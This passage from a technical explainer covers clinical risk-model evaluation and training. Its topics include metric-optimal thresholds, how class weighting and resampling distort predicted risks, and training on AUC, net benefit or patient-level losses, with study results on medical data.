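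Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, prove a similar result for many metrics based on counts of true and false positives and negatives. Let TP be the share of all patients who are true positives, and F the share whom the model flags. The metrics have the form

(c₀ + c₁TP + c₂F) / (d₀ + d₁TP + d₂F)

where the c's and d's are constants. For the usual metrics of this kind, no classifier can do better than one that flags every patient whose true risk exceeds

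δ = (d₂L − c₂) / (c₁ − d₁L)

where L is the best attainable value of the metric. The F1 score, for example, is 2TP/(π + F), where π is the prevalence, so its best threshold is L/2. Net benefit also has this form, and for it the formula gives the threshold probability itself.

The next table applies the formula to the model from the first section, which sorts 1,000 patients into groups with risks of 60%, 30%, 10% and 2.5%.

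| Metric | Best threshold | Patients flagged | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50 | 91% |
| F1 score | 24% | 150 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | 10% (the prevalence) | 150 or 400 | 75% |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 5% | 400 | 0.068 |

The developer gets the best value of each of the four metrics from the same model by changing the cutoff. A similar approach works when a minimum specificity is required, because flagging patients from highest to lowest true risk finds the largest number of ill patients for any given number of false positives (the Neyman-Pearson lemma).

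The best threshold for F1 depends on the best attainable F1, which a developer does not know in advance. Koyejo and colleagues therefore split the data in two, estimate the risks on one part with a proper loss such as log loss, and choose the threshold that maximizes F1 on the other part. They prove that, with enough data, this method comes as close as desired to the best attainable F1.

The proof shows that a low log loss and a well-chosen threshold are enough for any of these metrics if the estimated risks approach the true risks. Clinical model selection is still necessary when they don't. Models A and B, the two calibrated models from the second section, each separate patients only partly, and no threshold would make model A as useful as model B to a clinic that acts at a risk of 10%.

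### Poor ranking near the cutoff

Moving the threshold selects a different point on the model's ROC curve but leaves the curve unchanged. With 90 false positives, model J found 60 affected patients and model K found 70. To find 70 with model J, the clinic would have to lower the cutoff and accept roughly 120 more false positives. Recalibration that preserves the order of the patients also leaves the curve unchanged. To find more affected patients without adding false positives, the developer has to select a model that ranks patients better, such as K, or train one if there is none among the candidates.

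A developer can tell a ranking problem from a threshold problem by letting each model use its own best cutoff. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) compares models that screen for opioid misuse. At a threshold probability of 10%, a tuned model had a net benefit of 0.048, compared with 0.046 for RUSBoost, which discards some examples of the more common class during training. RUSBoost had the highest net benefit at thresholds from 20% to 30%.

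However, RUSBoost's net benefit falls in a straight line as the odds of the threshold rise, as happens when a model flags the same patients at every threshold. The comparison therefore seems to use a fixed cutoff for each model, and the models' ranking might change if the cutoffs moved with the threshold.

### What class weighting and resampling do to the risks

When a condition is rare, many developers try to balance the training data. Some give ill patients more weight in the loss. Others use random undersampling, which discards some healthy patients, or random oversampling, which repeats ill ones. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial ill patients by interpolating between similar real ones.

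These methods change the risks that the model learns. If the log loss counts each ill patient w times, the prediction p with the lowest expected loss for a patient with a true risk of q satisfies

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

At a prevalence of 10%, balancing the classes requires a w of 9. True risks of 2.5%, 10%, 30% and 60% then become 19%, 50%, 79% and 93%. The patients stay in the same order, and a cutoff of 50% flags the same people as a cutoff of 10% did before. But a clinic that kept its 10% cutoff would flag everyone.

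The distortion is larger for rarer outcomes. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) describes a model whose developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. With these weights, the formula would turn a true risk of 0.8% into a predicted risk of 50%.

A developer who knows w can undo the change by dividing the predicted odds by w, as in the earlier correction for a different prevalence. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) used simulations and records from a large stroke trial to test a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. The correction generally improved calibration and left the AUC the same.

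### Tests of resampling on medical data

Resampling would be worthwhile if it improved the ranking. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumors, 20% of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

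The AUC on test patients was about 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. At a 50% cutoff, the ordinary model trained on the original data found only 31% of the malignant tumors, with a specificity of 96%. Resampling raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to around 75%. Lowering the original model's cutoff to 19%, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, had nearly the same effect.

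The resampled models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four. This matches the formula, because benign tumors outnumbered malignant ones by 4.2 to 1 in the training data. At thresholds of 30% or more, these models had a negative net benefit, so a clinic would have done better to treat nobody than to act on the risks they predicted.

The researchers also simulated 24 scenarios, in which resampling did not systematically improve the AUC. Undersampling often lowered the AUC because it discards so much data. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, it leaves about 25 ill patients and 25 healthy ones.

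*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to more flexible algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost. In all 18 scenarios, models trained without a correction were calibrated at least as well as those trained with one. Recalibration did not always fix the miscalibration caused by the corrections, but it adjusted only the average predicted risk, which cannot help when the risks are too spread out or too close together.

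*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in total. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score usually got worse.

In one case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking probably got worse near the top, where a clinic that can accept few false alarms would operate. The Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, mostly because the predicted risks were too high. A developer who used a proper score to compare the forests trained with and without undersampling, without first recalibrating them, would have rejected the one with the higher AUC.

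Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) report much larger gains in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmissions among 7,570 urology patients, and the AUC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to between 0.90 and 0.96 when they trained it on data with artificial patients.

The way they measured performance probably explains the increase. They appear to have cross-validated within each resampled data set, so artificial patients derived from the same real patient could be in both the training and validation folds. Undersampling, which creates no artificial patients, raised the AUC only to 0.83.

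Class weights do little harm if the clinic sets its cutoff from the ranked scores. The twin-pregnancy project, for example, trained its network with a balanced loss but needed only a cutoff with 90% specificity. If clinicians will read the scores as risks, the developer has to recalibrate them first.

### Training on the ranking

A developer can also try to build the clinical goal into the training loss. AUC depends on how many pairs of ill and healthy patients the model ranks correctly. That count is not differentiable, but a smooth penalty on the difference between a pair's two scores is. One common choice is

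ln(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ is the ill patient's score and sⱼ the healthy patient's. If the ill patient scores two points higher, the penalty is 0.13, and if the healthy patient does, it is 2.13. The training loss is the average over all pairs.

A partial AUC such as sliver AUC averages over only the pairs that include the highest-scoring healthy patients. In the earlier example of 30 twin and 300 single pregnancies, 90% sliver AUC uses only 900 of the 9,000 pairs.

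Focusing on fewer pairs makes training noisier. Neural networks usually train on small batches, and a batch of 32 exams from this data set would contain about three twin pregnancies and three of the highest-scoring single pregnancies, which form about nine relevant pairs. The scores also need recalibration after training, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

### Training on net benefit

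Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, propose training some medical models to optimize net benefit. They argue that a model trained on an unweighted loss, such as mean squared error, may not have the highest net benefit. They mention preliminary evidence of this and call for research into when it happens.

Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, tested the idea. Net benefit changes only when a patient's risk crosses the threshold t, so they replaced the yes-or-no decision with a smooth one:

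Smooth net benefit = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ × σ(k(pᵢ − t))

Here vᵢ is 1 for a patient with the condition and −t/(1 − t) for one without it, σ is the logistic function, and k sets how sharp the decision is. With a threshold t of 10% and k = 10, a patient with a predicted risk of 15% counts as 62% treated. A larger k approximates the real decision more closely, but then only patients near the threshold affect training. The researchers therefore started from a model trained on log loss, raised k from 1 to 4 to 10, and kept the checkpoint with the highest actual net benefit.

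Training on net benefit should help most when the model is too simple. Suppose risk rises slowly with a laboratory value up to some point and steeply above it. Logistic regression fits one straight line to the log-odds, and with log loss the slope of that line falls between the two true slopes. Training on net benefit can fit the line to the risk near the threshold and ignore the rest. In a constructed example of this kind, the net benefit was 0.036 with log loss, and the best attainable was 0.063.

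Training on smooth net benefit brought no such gain on real data from the Framingham study, where the models predicted coronary heart disease within 15 years for 3,781 people, 630 of whom developed it. At thresholds around 10%, it lowered the actual net benefit of logistic regression from 0.0967 to 0.0948, a loss of about two true positives per 1,000 people. Generalized additive models, which fit a flexible curve to each input, did not improve either, and neither did XGBoost.

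Gorgels and colleagues also used 44 general data sets with thresholds based on the prevalence. The table gives the average net benefit divided by the prevalence, so a perfect model scores 1. It leaves out comparisons where logistic regression had almost no net benefit or was nearly perfect with both losses.

| Model | Trained on log loss | Trained on smooth net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.567 | 0.577 |
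| Generalized additive model | 0.592 | 0.563 |
| XGBoost | 0.675 | 0.672 to 0.674 |

The gain for logistic regression was small, and its 95% interval just included zero. The gain tended to be larger on data sets where XGBoost clearly beat logistic regression, which suggests that the new loss partly made up for a model that was too simple. Switching to XGBoost and keeping log loss raised the score about eleven times as much as changing the loss did. With smaller training samples, the gain from the new loss disappeared.

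The XGBoost result also suggests that selecting models by net benefit helps little when the candidates are flexible models already tuned by log loss. The researchers chose the settings for the extra training by net benefit on validation folds, and could keep the original model if net benefit did not improve, but the selected models still did slightly worse on test data. However, few of the data sets were medical, and clinicians did not choose the thresholds.

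Gorgels and colleagues also tried recalibrating the log-loss models using only patients with risks near the threshold. This made little difference to logistic regression and lowered XGBoost's score from 0.675 to 0.654 or 0.630, depending on the method. The drop may have occurred because they fitted the recalibration on the training data, where a flexible model's risks look more accurate than they are. Recalibrating on separate data would have been a fairer test.

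### Training on patients instead of objects

When a clinic judges patients but the model scores frames or cells, the developer could also train on a patient-level loss. Delahunt and colleagues advise selecting models at the patient level but often prefer to train on objects, for three reasons:

- *Numbers.* Most data sets have far fewer patients than objects, so a loss summed over patients is coarse. With parasites or abnormal cells, there can be thousands of objects per patient.
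- *Difficulty.* An image network can readily learn what a parasite looks like, whereas "infected patient" is a harder thing to recognize directly.
- *Use in the clinic.* Clinicians who look for the objects themselves can check a model that marks them, which may build trust and lets the model assist them instead of deciding alone.

These arguments are based on experience, and the paper does not compare the two kinds of training. Its twin-pregnancy network gives one score per exam, so it was presumably trained on exam-level labels.

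A patient-level loss can also penalize errors that an object-level loss barely registers. Under the any-frame rule, with independent errors, a patient's risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the predicted risk for frame i. This formula is differentiable, so a developer can train on it. If a model gives each of a healthy patient's seven frames a risk of 5%, the average log loss per frame is only 0.05. But the patient's risk is 30%, and the patient-level log loss is 0.36. To bring the patient's risk down to 5%, the model has to lower the risk of each frame to 0.7%.

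In pathology, developers often have no labels for individual objects, because hospital records usually give only a diagnosis for the whole slide. Multiple-instance learning uses that diagnosis as the label. A slide may contain thousands of patches. The network processes each one, a pooling step combines the results into one prediction for the slide, and the loss compares this prediction with the diagnosis.

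If the pooling step takes the highest patch score, each slide updates the network through a single patch. Attention pooling instead takes a weighted average of the patches, with weights learned during training, so each slide updates the network through many patches.

Delahunt and colleagues' reasons apply only partly to the breast tissue classifiers of Hernandez and colleagues, described earlier. Those classifiers overfitted after a few epochs, which fits the first reason, but they still ranked atypical slides fairly well, probably because they used features from a large pretrained network.

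Pretraining also weakens the second reason, because the classifier no longer has to learn what tissue looks like from the slide labels alone. As for the third, attention weights can show a pathologist which patches influenced the result, but a patch with a high weight does not necessarily contain disease. If experts have already marked the objects, as they often do for malaria parasites, a detector trained on those marks produces output that is easier for the clinician to check.
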